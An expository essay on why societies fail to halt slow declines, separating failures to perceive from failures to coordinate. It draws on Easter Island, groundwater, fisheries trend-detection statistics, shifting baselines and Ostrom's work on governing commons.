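# Failure to perceive and failure to coordinate in slow societal decline

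## Two ways a society can fail to stop its own decline

Societies sometimes let a resource or an institution that they depend on run down over decades, although they have the means to stop. Broadly, either the people who could have stopped the decline did not know about it, or they knew and carried on. The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, recalled that students in his course on collapsed societies at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know what the Easter Islanders said as they were cutting down their last palm tree. In Diamond's telling, the islanders felled the forest that gave them canoes and held their soil in place, and nine in ten of them then died. Researchers now dispute whether the population collapsed. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, defended a collapse, but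 Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, used 15 islanders' genomes to reject a severe crash in the 1600s. The loss of the forest is not in doubt, but *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025) attributes it both to human clearing and to rats that kept the palms from regenerating.

Joseph Tainter, whose *The Collapse of Complex Societies* is by Diamond's account the most cited book on the subject, doubted that environmental mismanagement could explain the ancient collapses. He reasoned that once a society's members or administrators see that their resource base is deteriorating, they will presumably take rational steps, and that allocating labour to such problems may be one of the things complex societies do best. This reasoning holds only if people in a position to act notice the deterioration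 and then do something about it.

Diamond's earlier answer combined both failures. In *Easter Island's End*, Diamond (1995) supposed that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs, whose jobs depended on felling trees, would have overridden any islander who warned against it. A few lines later he wrote that the change from one year to the next would have been hard to detect, and that nobody would have noticed the felling of the last small palm. Both accounts may be true of different decades, but they describe different failures, because the chiefs could override a warning only if somebody had noticed the problem. The students' invented excuses for the man with the axe, which Diamond (2005) repeated in *How Societies Fail-And Sometimes Succeed*, divide in the same way. "We need more research" is the reply of someone who doubts that there is much of a problem, while "This is MY tree, MY property!" could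 come from someone who has no doubt that there is one.

By 2003 Diamond had sorted the reasons groups fail to deal with their problems into four "somewhat fuzzily delineated" stages. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, as the Norse settlers of Iceland did when they cleared land that they took to be like Norway's and lost half the topsoil to the sea within a few generations. It may fail to perceive a problem that already exists, as the first farmers on the Pacific island of Mangareva did because they had no way of seeing that the soil under lush vegetation held few nutrients. It may perceive the problem but not try to solve it, often because somebody benefits from the decline. Or it may try and not succeed, as Montana has with leafy spurge, a weed with roots 20 feet deep. A failure to perceive, in the broad sense, includes Diamond's second stage and also those failures to anticipate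 in which people set off a decline without knowing it. A failure to coordinate belongs to the third stage, failing to try. Trying without success is a separate matter, although a failure to perceive or to coordinate can cause it by delaying action until too little time is left.

A failure to perceive is a decline that continues because those who could stop it do not know that it is happening or how serious it is. The definition includes seriousness because people can know that this year's harvest is poor and take it for an ordinary bad year, especially if each generation treats the conditions of its own youth as normal (a shifting baseline). A failure to coordinate is a decline that is widely known and continues anyway. The term covers commons dilemmas, in which each party gains by taking more of a shared resource but all lose if all do so; insulated elites, whose wealth or position shields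 them from the harm; and short horizons, in which people give little weight to costs that arrive after the next election, contract or loan repayment. "Coordinate" is a loose word for some of these cases, since an elite that profits from a decline may be very well coordinated.

Both definitions depend on who knows about the decline, and knowledge is rarely shared across a whole society. Sometimes only one observer has noticed, or only the experts, the officials or most of the public. Diamond gives the example of a timber company that owns more of Montana than any other private landowner but has its headquarters in Seattle. Its executives may not realise that weeds are overrunning their forest, although anyone walking the land could tell them. A society has perceived a problem, for the purposes of the definition, when the people able to stop it know about it. If a biologist has the figures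 and the minister does not, the society has not yet perceived the problem. If the minister has them but the public does not, it depends on whether the minister could have acted without public support. Even when everybody knows, each person may believe that few others do, which makes it risky to act first.

### Two tests and a salty well

Two tests help to separate the failures in a particular case. They are working tools rather than established terms, and neither is Diamond's. The information test is whether the parties would have stopped the decline if someone had publicly told all of them the truth in time. If so, that suggests a failure to perceive. If not, the agreement test is whether all the parties who decide would accept an enforceable agreement to stop. If they would, the case is a commons dilemma, because every party wanted restraint and lacked only the assurance that the others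 would keep to it. If they would not, the case is a conflict of interest, because at least one of the deciding parties prefers the decline to the terms on offer.

In an invented village on a dry coast, thirty households draw on one well. Since they began to grow vegetables for sale, they have pumped water faster than rain can replace it, and seawater is seeping in. The salt rises too slowly for anyone to taste the difference from one year to the next, and the villagers blame their thin crops on bad seed. An engineer tests the water and explains the results at a village meeting. The households then water their crops less and the salt stops rising, so the answer to the information test is yes.

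If everyone can already taste the salt, the engineer has nothing new to tell them. They face a commons dilemma, because each household keeps pumping for fear that a neighbour would take whatever it left, yet all thirty would sign a contract that set a ration for each household, put a meter on the pump and fined cheating. The problem is different if four families have rainwater tanks, own most of the vegetable plots and can veto any ration. These families will have clean water whatever happens to the well, and they vote no. A better-drafted contract will not change their votes, but a payment from the other households might.

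West Basin, a body of groundwater in Los Angeles County, is a real counterpart to the village that can taste the salt. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) traces its history. Users of the basins in that area began to take more than the safe yield in the 1930s, and West Basin, the lowest in the series and next to the ocean, suffered most. Pumpers noticed the water level falling and word spread about the salt, but the damage continued. Each pumper still had a reason to take more, since another user would extract any water they left.

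The arrangement that stopped it took about 20 years to build. The water producers formed a voluntary association to share what a state agency knew about the basin, and they used the courts to establish how much water the basin could supply and who was taking it. They then drew up a plan to cut total pumping to the safe yield. The plan became binding only once 80 percent of the users had signed, so no one had to risk cutting back alone. The state agency became the permanent monitor, and a final court judgment later extended the limits to everyone. A new public water district imported fresh water to make up the shortfall, which presumably made the cuts easier to accept. Blomquist and Ostrom concluded from about 55 years of data that pumping had come down to the safe yield and that seawater had done no further damage to water quality.

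West Basin is less clear-cut than the invented village. Pumpers who knew about the salt did not know the basin's capacity or who all the other users were, and they could not have written the contract without those facts. Information was therefore necessary there, though not sufficient. The agreement test also requires every party to accept, whereas in West Basin a large majority backed by a court was enough.

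Both tests rest on counterfactuals, which limits what they can show. Nobody can replay a decline with an early warning added, and someone who knows the outcome may too easily imagine that a warning would have worked. Denial makes this harder to judge because, as Diamond points out, people can suppress a perception that is too painful, and then they have received the information but cannot use it.

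A society can also fail at several stages in turn. The village might spend ten years not knowing about the salt, ten more knowing about it but still pumping, and another ten trying to save a well that can no longer be saved. The information test gives a yes for year five and a no for year fifteen, so any verdict needs a date. A long case such as the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland may need separate verdicts for several dates and for each group involved.

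### The point of no return

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer reverse a decline, even if they see it and agree to act. It often comes before the harm is obvious. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied the warning signs of ecological regime shifts, in which an ecosystem passes into a different and persistent state, as when a clear lake turns murky. They found that the indicators rise sharply only once a shift has begun, which is often too late for managers to avert it. They therefore argue against waiting for evidence of damage before acting. They recommend that researchers define critical levels for the indicators in advance rather than watch for changes in them, and add that society needs to respond faster.

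Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction for artificial intelligence in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day*. He argues that the date to worry about is when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly, which might be years before superhuman systems are deployed. If people lose influence gradually, any single date can only be an approximation.

A society that notices its decline late may end up in the same place as one that never notices. But in its last years it may hold meetings, reach an agreement and spend a great deal of money trying to stop the decline, while a society that never notices makes no decision about it. A historian who looks only at those years will find plenty of alarm and may wrongly conclude that information was never the problem. The information test includes the words "in time" to avoid this mistake.

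How early a warning must come depends on how long the parties need to agree and act. If the village well passes its point of no return in year 30, and the households need five years to agree on a ration and put it into effect, a warning in year 27 is too late. The same warning would be early enough if they needed only a month. West Basin needed 20 years, so a warning may have to come that far ahead. Diamond's example of efforts "too little, begun too late" is a reported release of 32 foxes in Tasmania. Environmentalists learned of it around March 2002 and begged the government to exterminate the foxes before the breeding season, which they expected to begin around July. The government committed a million dollars around June, when one round of litters threatened to increase the number of foxes from 32 to 128.

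### Different remedies

The two failures need different remedies. People who do not know about a decline need someone to measure it and tell them, while those who know and continue need different incentives or an authority that enforces a limit. More salt readings alone would not have slowed the pumping in West Basin, and a fine for overpumping does little good in a village that does not know how much is too much. *Low-cost informational intervention reduced drinking water arsenic exposure in Bangladesh* similarly divides approaches into informational, incentive and institutional ones, and describes the evidence that information alone changes behaviour as mixed.

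Arsenic in well water is close to a pure failure to perceive. It has no taste, smell or colour, so only a test can reveal it, and a household with a contaminated well gains by switching to a safe one whatever its neighbours do. Yet testing has only partly solved the problem. *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts* reports that 58 percent of participants with unsafe wells switched after a programme that combined testing and labelling with village health campaigns. In an adjacent area that had the tests without the extra health education, 27 percent of households stopped using their unsafe wells, and elsewhere in Bangladesh 38 percent switched. The areas may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of the campaigns. *Well‐Switching to Reduce Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh* reports switching rates of 30 to 60 percent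 and finds that demand for tests drops rapidly at any price that could sustain a commercial service. It recommends testing the wells for free and giving every household the results.

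## Why a slow decline can go unnoticed

Some declines have causes that people cannot see without instruments, such as the loss of soil nutrients on Mangareva. Diamond also cites Australia and parts of the US Southwest. Rain had washed most of the nutrients out of the ground there long before anyone farmed it, and settlers misjudged the soil because most of what remained was in the plants. Clearing the vegetation removed those nutrients, and crops quickly exhausted the rest. Only chemical analysis could have revealed the problem, and it wasn't available until modern times.

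The farmers must have seen their harvests fail, but they could not see the stock of nutrients that the harvests depended on, and a good harvest is a poor guide to how much of that stock is left. Fisheries have the same problem. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status of large-bodied Serranid fisheries*, a study of groupers and other big fish in a lagoon complex in north-western Mexico, reports that catches rose by 225 percent in 13 years. Yet according to the fishers, the maximum size of the fish had fallen by 30 percent over four decades, and their maximum weight by 57 percent. Catches can rise while a stock shrinks if more boats go out or each boat fishes harder, so someone who looked only at the catches would have thought the fishery was thriving.

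Sometimes the damage is easy to see, but the person who could stop it is elsewhere. Diamond calls this the problem of distant managers. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Diamond only supposes that the timber executives in Seattle are unaware of the weeds on their company's land, and a company could just as well know about the weeds and decide that they cost too much to remove.

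Distant managers also depend on figures that other people compile. Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, said that the world's fish landings had been declining since the late 1980s and that over-reporting from China had long hidden the decline. A fisher in one port could have known that the local catch was falling, but anyone who wanted the world total had to add up national reports, and one large country's error was enough to change the direction of the reported trend.

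### A trend hidden by good and bad years

Diamond thinks an even more common reason for missing a problem is that wide fluctuations conceal a slow trend. One summer may be three degrees warmer than the last and a later one four degrees cooler, which makes a small yearly rise hard to see.

Take an invented fish stock of 1,000 tonnes that shrinks by 20 tonnes a year, or 2 percent of its starting level. A biologist surveys it once a year. Fish have good and bad years and the sampling is imperfect, so the results scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 300 tonnes, which means that about two surveys in three land within 300 tonnes of the line. The biologist draws the best-fitting straight line through the results and wants to know whether its slope is real. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

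standard error = s × √(12 / (n³ − n))

Here s is the scatter of 300 tonnes and n is the number of yearly surveys. The term n³ − n reflects how spread out the surveys are in time, since the squared distances of the years from the middle of the record add up to (n³ − n)/12. Because n is cubed, doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds, while halving the scatter only cuts it by half.

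The biologist also has to choose a standard of proof. Under the usual two-sided 5 percent test, a slope counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a stable stock would produce a false alarm one time in twenty. If the true slope were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would miss it about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline (80 percent power), the true slope must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or at least 2.8 in total. Since the true slope is 20 tonnes a year, the standard error must be no more than about 7.1 tonnes a year.

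After ten annual surveys, the standard error of the estimated trend is 33 tonnes a year, larger than the actual decline of 20 tonnes a year, and the biologist has about a 9 percent chance of detecting the decline. After 20 surveys, the standard error is 11.6 tonnes a year and the chance is about 40 percent. The standard error doesn't fall below 7.1 tonnes a year, the level needed for an 80 percent chance of detection, until the 28th survey. By then, 27 years after the first survey, the stock has lost 540 of its 1,000 tonnes.

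The result changes with the size of the loss and of the scatter, both given here as a share of the starting level:

| Loss per year | Scatter | Yearly surveys needed | Lost by the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 18 | 34% |
| 2% | 30% | 28 | 54% |
| 2% | 60% | 44 | 86% |
| 1% | 30% | 44 | 43% |
| 4% | 30% | 18 | 68% |

In the last two rows, the slower decline does less damage before anyone detects it. A stock that loses 1 percent a year takes 44 annual surveys to show a detectable decline, but by then it has lost less than a stock that loses 4 percent a year has lost after 18. A slow decline is therefore safer for a society that keeps one unbroken record. Keeping that record is difficult, however, because 44 years is longer than most careers.

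Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out how the number of surveys, the scatter in the counts and the rate of change relate to the risks of finding a false trend and missing a real one. Gerrodette warned that a steadily declining population may reach zero before anyone detects the trend if the counts are noisy enough. The paper applies the method to California sea otters, for which a single aerial count had a scatter of about 13 percent. With one flight a year for five years, observers had only a 40 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent rise in the population, and only a slightly better chance of detecting a 30 percent fall.

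The calculation for the fish stock assumes that the stock declines in a straight line, that the biologist surveys it every year, and that the scatter is normally distributed, stays the same size as the stock shrinks and is known in advance. A biologist who had to estimate the scatter from the same surveys would need slightly longer. The calculation also assumes that the biologist runs the test only once, because testing afresh every year would produce more false alarms.

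The assumption most likely to fail is that each year's scatter is independent of the previous year's. Good years often follow good years, and this persistence can produce a good run followed by a bad one that looks just like a decline. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) therefore examines how often a record with the same persistence, but no outside cause, would show a trend as large as the observed one. A persistent record usually has to be longer than the simple formula implies to rule out chance.

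The time needed to detect a trend varies widely among real populations. In *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, White (2019) examined every possible shorter stretch of 822 vertebrate population records, mostly of birds and each at least 35 years long. A population's minimum time was the length at which 80 percent of the stretches had a statistically significant slope, and it averaged 15.9 years. About 72 percent of the populations needed at least 10 years and 30.7 percent needed at least 20. Ray-finned fish, which include most fish people eat, typically needed more than 20. The invented stock's time is therefore fairly long for an animal population but not unusual for a fish. White's method did not correct for persistence, so some of the shorter times may reflect natural swings that only looked like trends.

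A manager who cannot wait 28 years can survey more often within each year and average the results. Four independent surveys a year would halve the part of the scatter that comes from sampling error, but they would not reduce the real variation between good and bad years. The manager can also accept weaker evidence. If the biologist tests only for a decline and tolerates a false alarm one time in five, 20 annual surveys are enough, by which time the stock has lost 38 percent. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, since a fishing community that has to stay in port for a year because of one may not forgive the biologist.

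### Shifting baselines

According to Diamond, politicians use the term "creeping normalcy" for slow trends concealed by fluctuations. His account of it also includes a second effect, that people's idea of what is normal moves along with the trend. Fluctuations can hide a decline even from someone with perfect records, while an observer who has no record and compares this year only with the last few can miss a decline that has no fluctuations, because their standard moves with it.

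The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave the moving standard its usual name in a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judges later changes against the stocks at the start of its own career. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and uses those as its baseline, so even people whose job is to measure fish can lose track of how many there used to be. In the 2016 talk, Pauly illustrated this with photographs of anglers and their trophy fish at Key West, Florida, taken in 1956, in the 1980s and in 2007. The caption for the 1980s reads "They are still happy and proud".

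Suppose one biologist surveys the fish stock for 14 years and a successor surveys it for the next 14, and each looks only at their own surveys. Each has about a one in six chance of detecting the decline, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 31 percent. If the successor combined both sets of surveys, the chance would be about 80 percent. Both biologists can therefore miss the decline without forgetting anything or making a mistake.

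*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Sarah Papworth and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways that people lose track of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe that things were always as they are now. To claim either, the paper requires evidence that the environment really changed and that the changes people perceive are consistent with the biological data. Without the first condition, an old fisher's stories of bigger fish would count as evidence of decline even if the fish had never been bigger.

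The best-known evidence for generational amnesia comes from *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), for which Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common, although people still alive had caught them.

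Part of this difference would appear even in a stable fishery, because someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances of a record day, and more time to see a site go bad, than someone who has fished for five. Longer careers could hardly produce a 25-fold difference by themselves, but they do mean that the raw ratios overstate the amnesia. The ratios also measure only what each generation has experienced, and a young fisher who never caught a big grouper might have heard about them from a grandparent. The finding that few young fishers realized how abundant fish had once been is therefore better evidence of a lost baseline than the catch figures are.

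Other fisheries show a similar pattern. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers tended to describe larger declines since 1970 than younger ones did, and in the lagoon complex where catches had risen, only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic fall in numbers. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers (who haul nets in to the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. As the big fish ran out, the Brazilian fishers also began to target mainly species that had once been unimportant or used only as bait. A young fisher who can fill a boat with these species has little reason to suspect a decline.

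Evidence from outside fishing is more mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species, and found evidence of the syndrome. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020) adds that a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning that they knew well how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

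*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* did not find the effect among professionals. Managers' experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought birds were, had been at their peak or ought to be. A small sample can miss a real effect, but a power analysis indicated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. The study concludes that the syndrome may be less of a threat to conservation management than people had thought. Managers may have better access to counts than fishers do, but that explanation would fit Pauly's argument badly, because he was worried about the professionals. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues have since widened the concept in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* to include people who fail to notice that nature has recovered. They surveyed 1,018 people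 in the Chinese city of Harbin to estimate how common such errors are.

### How quickly people get used to a change

People may adjust to change much faster than generations turn over, which takes decades. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how long unusual temperatures remain a topic of conversation. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to identify those about weather. For each county and week of the year, they compared temperatures with the 1981–1990 average for the same week. Some places had warmed since then and others had cooled, which let them test whether a given temperature drew fewer tweets where it had recently been common.

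In the coldest quarter of the data, an unusually cold week drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years of such weeks. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Comment on unusual heat in hot, humid places faded even faster, although those estimates are less precise.

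To check whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat both went with a more negative mood, even after five to ten years of exposure. The weather apparently still made people unhappy long after they had stopped commenting on it.

Moore and colleagues then applied the same moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions century. The United States becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warm compared with what people would be used to by then, and 26 percent of years seem cooler than normal.

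Tweets measure what people find worth saying, which is different from what they believe. Someone can stop mentioning the heat and still know from the news or a thermometer that the climate has warmed. Moore and colleagues found that county-level belief in climate change was related to temperatures measured against the shifting baseline, but they call this an initial result. They also point out that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. The study is good evidence that people's sense of normal weather shifts quickly, but much weaker evidence that the public does not know about global warming, a trend scientists had been publishing all along.

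How a trend is shown also affects how serious people think it is. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter over the same period. Both graphs showed equally strong trends. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the lake group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and the temperature group at 6.6. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across these experiments, which had 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

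A further experiment suggested a reason. Neither the lake record nor the temperature record contained a sudden shift, but 73 percent of those who saw the lake record thought the pattern had clearly changed at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperatures. When frozen winters become less frequent and then stop, the change looks sudden. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion, though one that draws attention to a real trend.

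These experiments test how people read a graph, which people living through a decline don't have. All the participants saw 80 years at once, so they didn't have to remember earlier conditions. Even the temperature group rated the impact at 6.6, so they were not indifferent to it. The results suggest that most people will recognise a gradual change when they see all of it, and that a yes-or-no event such as a frozen lake makes the change easier to recognise.

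### The frog, the old and the archive

Writers on slow decline often compare society to a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays and dies in water that heats slowly. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of a "boiling frog" effect, though they call the metaphor apocryphal, and UC Davis, Moore's university, calls it "scientifically inaccurate". In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to get out of slowly heated water, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in it.

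The boiling frog is also a misleading image of people because the frog is alone in the pot and can judge the heat only by its own skin. A society has people of different ages, neighbours who come from elsewhere, and written records, and any of these can preserve a baseline that most people have lost. The lake experiments grew out of an example of this. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton, wanted to know how climate change had affected the town, which had escaped floods, droughts and wildfires. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts how Liu learned of a steep decline in skating on the local lake over the past century from old newspapers and from long-term residents, who had noticed it and regretted it.

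Old people's memories are not always a reliable baseline, though. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people widely believe morality has declined. PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023) describes this belief as an illusion at least 70 years old, but notes that the studies focused on the United States and could not determine its cause. *Stop Thinking You Know How Things Have Changed…Go Measure it* likewise warns that idealised memories of the past distort judgments about generational decline. An elder who says the young used to be politer may be wrong, yet sound as sure as one who correctly remembers bigger fish. A society that acted on every such complaint would respond to many declines that were not happening, which is why Papworth and colleagues wanted independent evidence that the environment had changed.

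### Has a decline ever escaped everyone?

Documented declines that nobody noticed at the time are hard to find, partly because a loss that nobody ever discovers can't be documented. Later researchers can still reconstruct losses that people missed at the time, and the exhausted soils of Mangareva are probably the best candidate. Diamond adds the medieval Greenlanders, who had difficulty recognising that their climate was getting colder, and the Maya of the Yucatán, whose climate was slowly drying. These cases are inferred from what people could have known, not from records of what they thought. Even on Mangareva, farmers could see that their crops were failing, but they didn't know the cause and so couldn't tell how serious the problem was.

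The studies of shifting baselines could not have found a decline that nobody knew about, because researchers can show that young fishers have lost a baseline only if old fishers or an archive have kept it. In each of the fisheries above, somebody knew, but that person did not always have a say over the fishing. An old man who remembers the groupers but no longer owns a boat cannot stop the decline, so the society can still fail to perceive it in the sense that matters. Asking him may be enough to remedy that failure.

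It is harder to establish whether people who learned the truth would act on it. In the British bird survey, Anthropocene Magazine reports, older participants were more likely to perceive the declines of house sparrows and tree pipits accurately, and also more likely to support conserving them. This is consistent with the idea that people who know about a decline will act on it, but older people may care more about birds for other reasons, and telling a researcher that sparrows deserve protection requires no sacrifice.

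## Why a decline that everyone sees can continue

In June 1989 the *New York Times* reported on overfishing at Georges Bank, about 150 miles off the New England coast, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of what they were in the 1960s. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom opened *Governing the Commons* (1990) with this story because nobody disputed the cause. "Everyone knows that the basic problem is overfishing", Ostrom wrote, but those concerned could not agree on what to do. Members of Congress wanted new laws, although the government enforced the existing ones only erratically. Fishers' representatives thought the fishing grounds would be in better shape if the government had never made its sporadic attempts to regulate them.

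People can know about a decline, regret it and keep causing it without being stupid or malicious. A small example with round numbers shows how.

### Ten boats

Ten boat owners share a fishing ground. Each can do some extra fishing, which earns that owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the stock. All ten share the damage equally, so each loses 2. If only one owner fishes extra, that owner gains 10, loses 2 and comes out 8 ahead. If all ten do, each gains 10 but loses 2 for each of the ten boats, or 20 in total, and ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had.

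| Other boats that fish extra | Result for an owner who holds back | Result for an owner who fishes extra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 |
| 6 | −12 | −4 |
| 9 | −18 | −10 |

In every row, an owner does 8 better by fishing extra than by holding back, so fishing extra is the better choice for each owner whatever they expect the others to do. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies a commons dilemma.

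Suppose a biologist explains the table to the owners and they all understand it. They now know they are heading for a loss of 10 each, but each still gains 8 by fishing extra, because the table already includes the damage. Information would help only if it changed the numbers. If the biologist found that one boat's extra fishing did 120 worth of damage, each owner's own share would be 12, more than the 10 earned by fishing extra, and all of them would stop without any agreement.

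In Diamond's version of the dilemma, people also fear, like West Basin's pumpers, that somebody else will take whatever they leave. In the ten-boat example, restraint does protect the stock, but a boat that holds back is still worse off.

### When each would hold back if the others did

In a second version of the example, extra fishing still earns an owner 10, but the stock is so close to collapse that if even one boat fishes extra, the stock collapses and every owner loses 30. If the other nine hold back, an owner who also holds back ends up with 0, while one who fishes extra gains 10, loses 30 and ends up with −20, so holding back is better. But if any other boat fishes extra, the stock will collapse anyway, and an owner loses 30 by holding back but only 20 by fishing extra.

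This is a coordination game in the strict sense, which is much narrower than "failure to coordinate". It has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody holds back and one in which nobody does, and each owner's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. An owner should hold back if the chance that all nine others will do so is more than one in three. If the owners decide independently, the chance is that high only when each of the nine is at least about 89 percent likely to hold back. In a fleet of 100 boats, each of the other owners must be about 99 percent likely to do so.

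The two situations need different remedies. In the first, the owners need enforcement, because everyone gains by breaking a promise and so a promise alone does little. The expected fine must be more than 8, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must be more than 32. In the second, the owners need assurance, and a public promise may be enough, because nobody wants to break it as long as they believe the others will keep it. Owners in either situation would sign an enforceable agreement, so the agreement test does not distinguish the two, but in the second they might manage without the enforcement.

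Real groups usually contain people of both kinds. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports an experiment in which players together had to invest enough to avert a shared loss. Letting them communicate their feelings and expectations improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups. It had no effect on free riders, but the more cooperative players became better at carrying on when the group fell behind. West Basin's pumpers used both remedies, with assurance from the 80 percent rule and enforcement from the monitor and the court judgment.

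### Hardin's pasture and Olson's groups

The best-known account of the commons dilemma is the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit but suffers only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin used the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation. As Ostrom points out, the idea was much older. Aristotle had remarked that people take the least care of what they hold in common, and in 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon wrote that a fish left in the sea is worthless to a fisherman because he can't be sure it will be there tomorrow.

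Hardin's remedy was "Mutual Coercion Mutually Agreed Upon". He argued that all social arrangements that make people behave responsibly involve coercion of some sort, and gave the example of bank robbery. "Mutually agreed upon" could include rules that users write themselves, but Ostrom notes that by 1978 Hardin saw private enterprise and socialism as the only alternatives to the commons.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common good unless somebody forces them to or rewards each of them separately for helping. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person would. According to Olson, members of a large group will not do so without force or separate rewards, even if they all agree about the common good and how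 to achieve it. Labour unions, for instance, usually cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership, because a worker who stays out gets the higher wage anyway.

Group size matters because it determines how much of the damage falls on the person who causes it. A sole owner of the fishing ground would bear all 20 of the damage from each boat's extra fishing and would not allow it. With two equal owners, each would bear 10, and the one who fished extra would just break even. With three or more, an owner who fished extra would gain more than they lost. An entry in the Dictionary of Economics says collective action can become possible if few enough people need to act or if there are "selective incentives", the separate rewards and penalties that Olson had in mind.

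Unequal ownership matters too, because a large member makes it more likely that somebody will act. If one company owns six of the ten boats, it bears 12 of the damage from each boat's extra fishing, so it will keep all six from fishing extra even if nobody else holds back. The four small owners can then go on fishing extra at its expense. Olson found it surprising that small groups tend toward this "exploitation" of the great by the small.

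### Communities that govern their own commons

Ostrom accepted the logic of these models but objected to using them as if herders and fishers were helpless to change their situation. The suspects in the original prisoner's dilemma can't change theirs because they are in jail, but herders and fishers often can, by meeting and making rules.

Ostrom also questioned the usual solution, a central agency that punishes overuse. In her example, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their animals and nothing if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing solves the problem if the agency never makes a mistake, because the overgrazer then gets only 9. But suppose the agency catches overgrazers 70 percent of the time and wrongly fines 30 percent of the herders who obey. An obedient herder whose neighbour also obeys now expects 9.4,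 while an overgrazer expects 9.6, so herders again do better by overgrazing. For a fine of 2 to work, the share of overgrazers fined must exceed the share of obedient herders fined by more than 50 percentage points.

In some countries central control made things worse. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had owned and looked after for generations. Some of the agencies in charge had too few foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid them so little that many took bribes. Ostrom argues that nationalisation removed the villagers' authority without replacing it, and so created the open access it was meant to prevent.

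People who share land can manage it themselves, as they do in Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people whose land has remained productive for centuries. A rule from 1517 says that no citizen may send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they can feed over the winter. The winter hay comes from private land, so each family's use of the pasture depends on its own hay supply, which it can't easily exaggerate. The official who enforces the rule can fine offenders and keep half the money. Cheating is also hard to hide, because the villagers count the cows to divide up the summer's cheese. For timber, a forester marks the trees, teams of households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decides who gets which stack.

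Between 1600 and 1867, thousands of Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common. By 1986, Margaret McKean, who studied them, had found no example of a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

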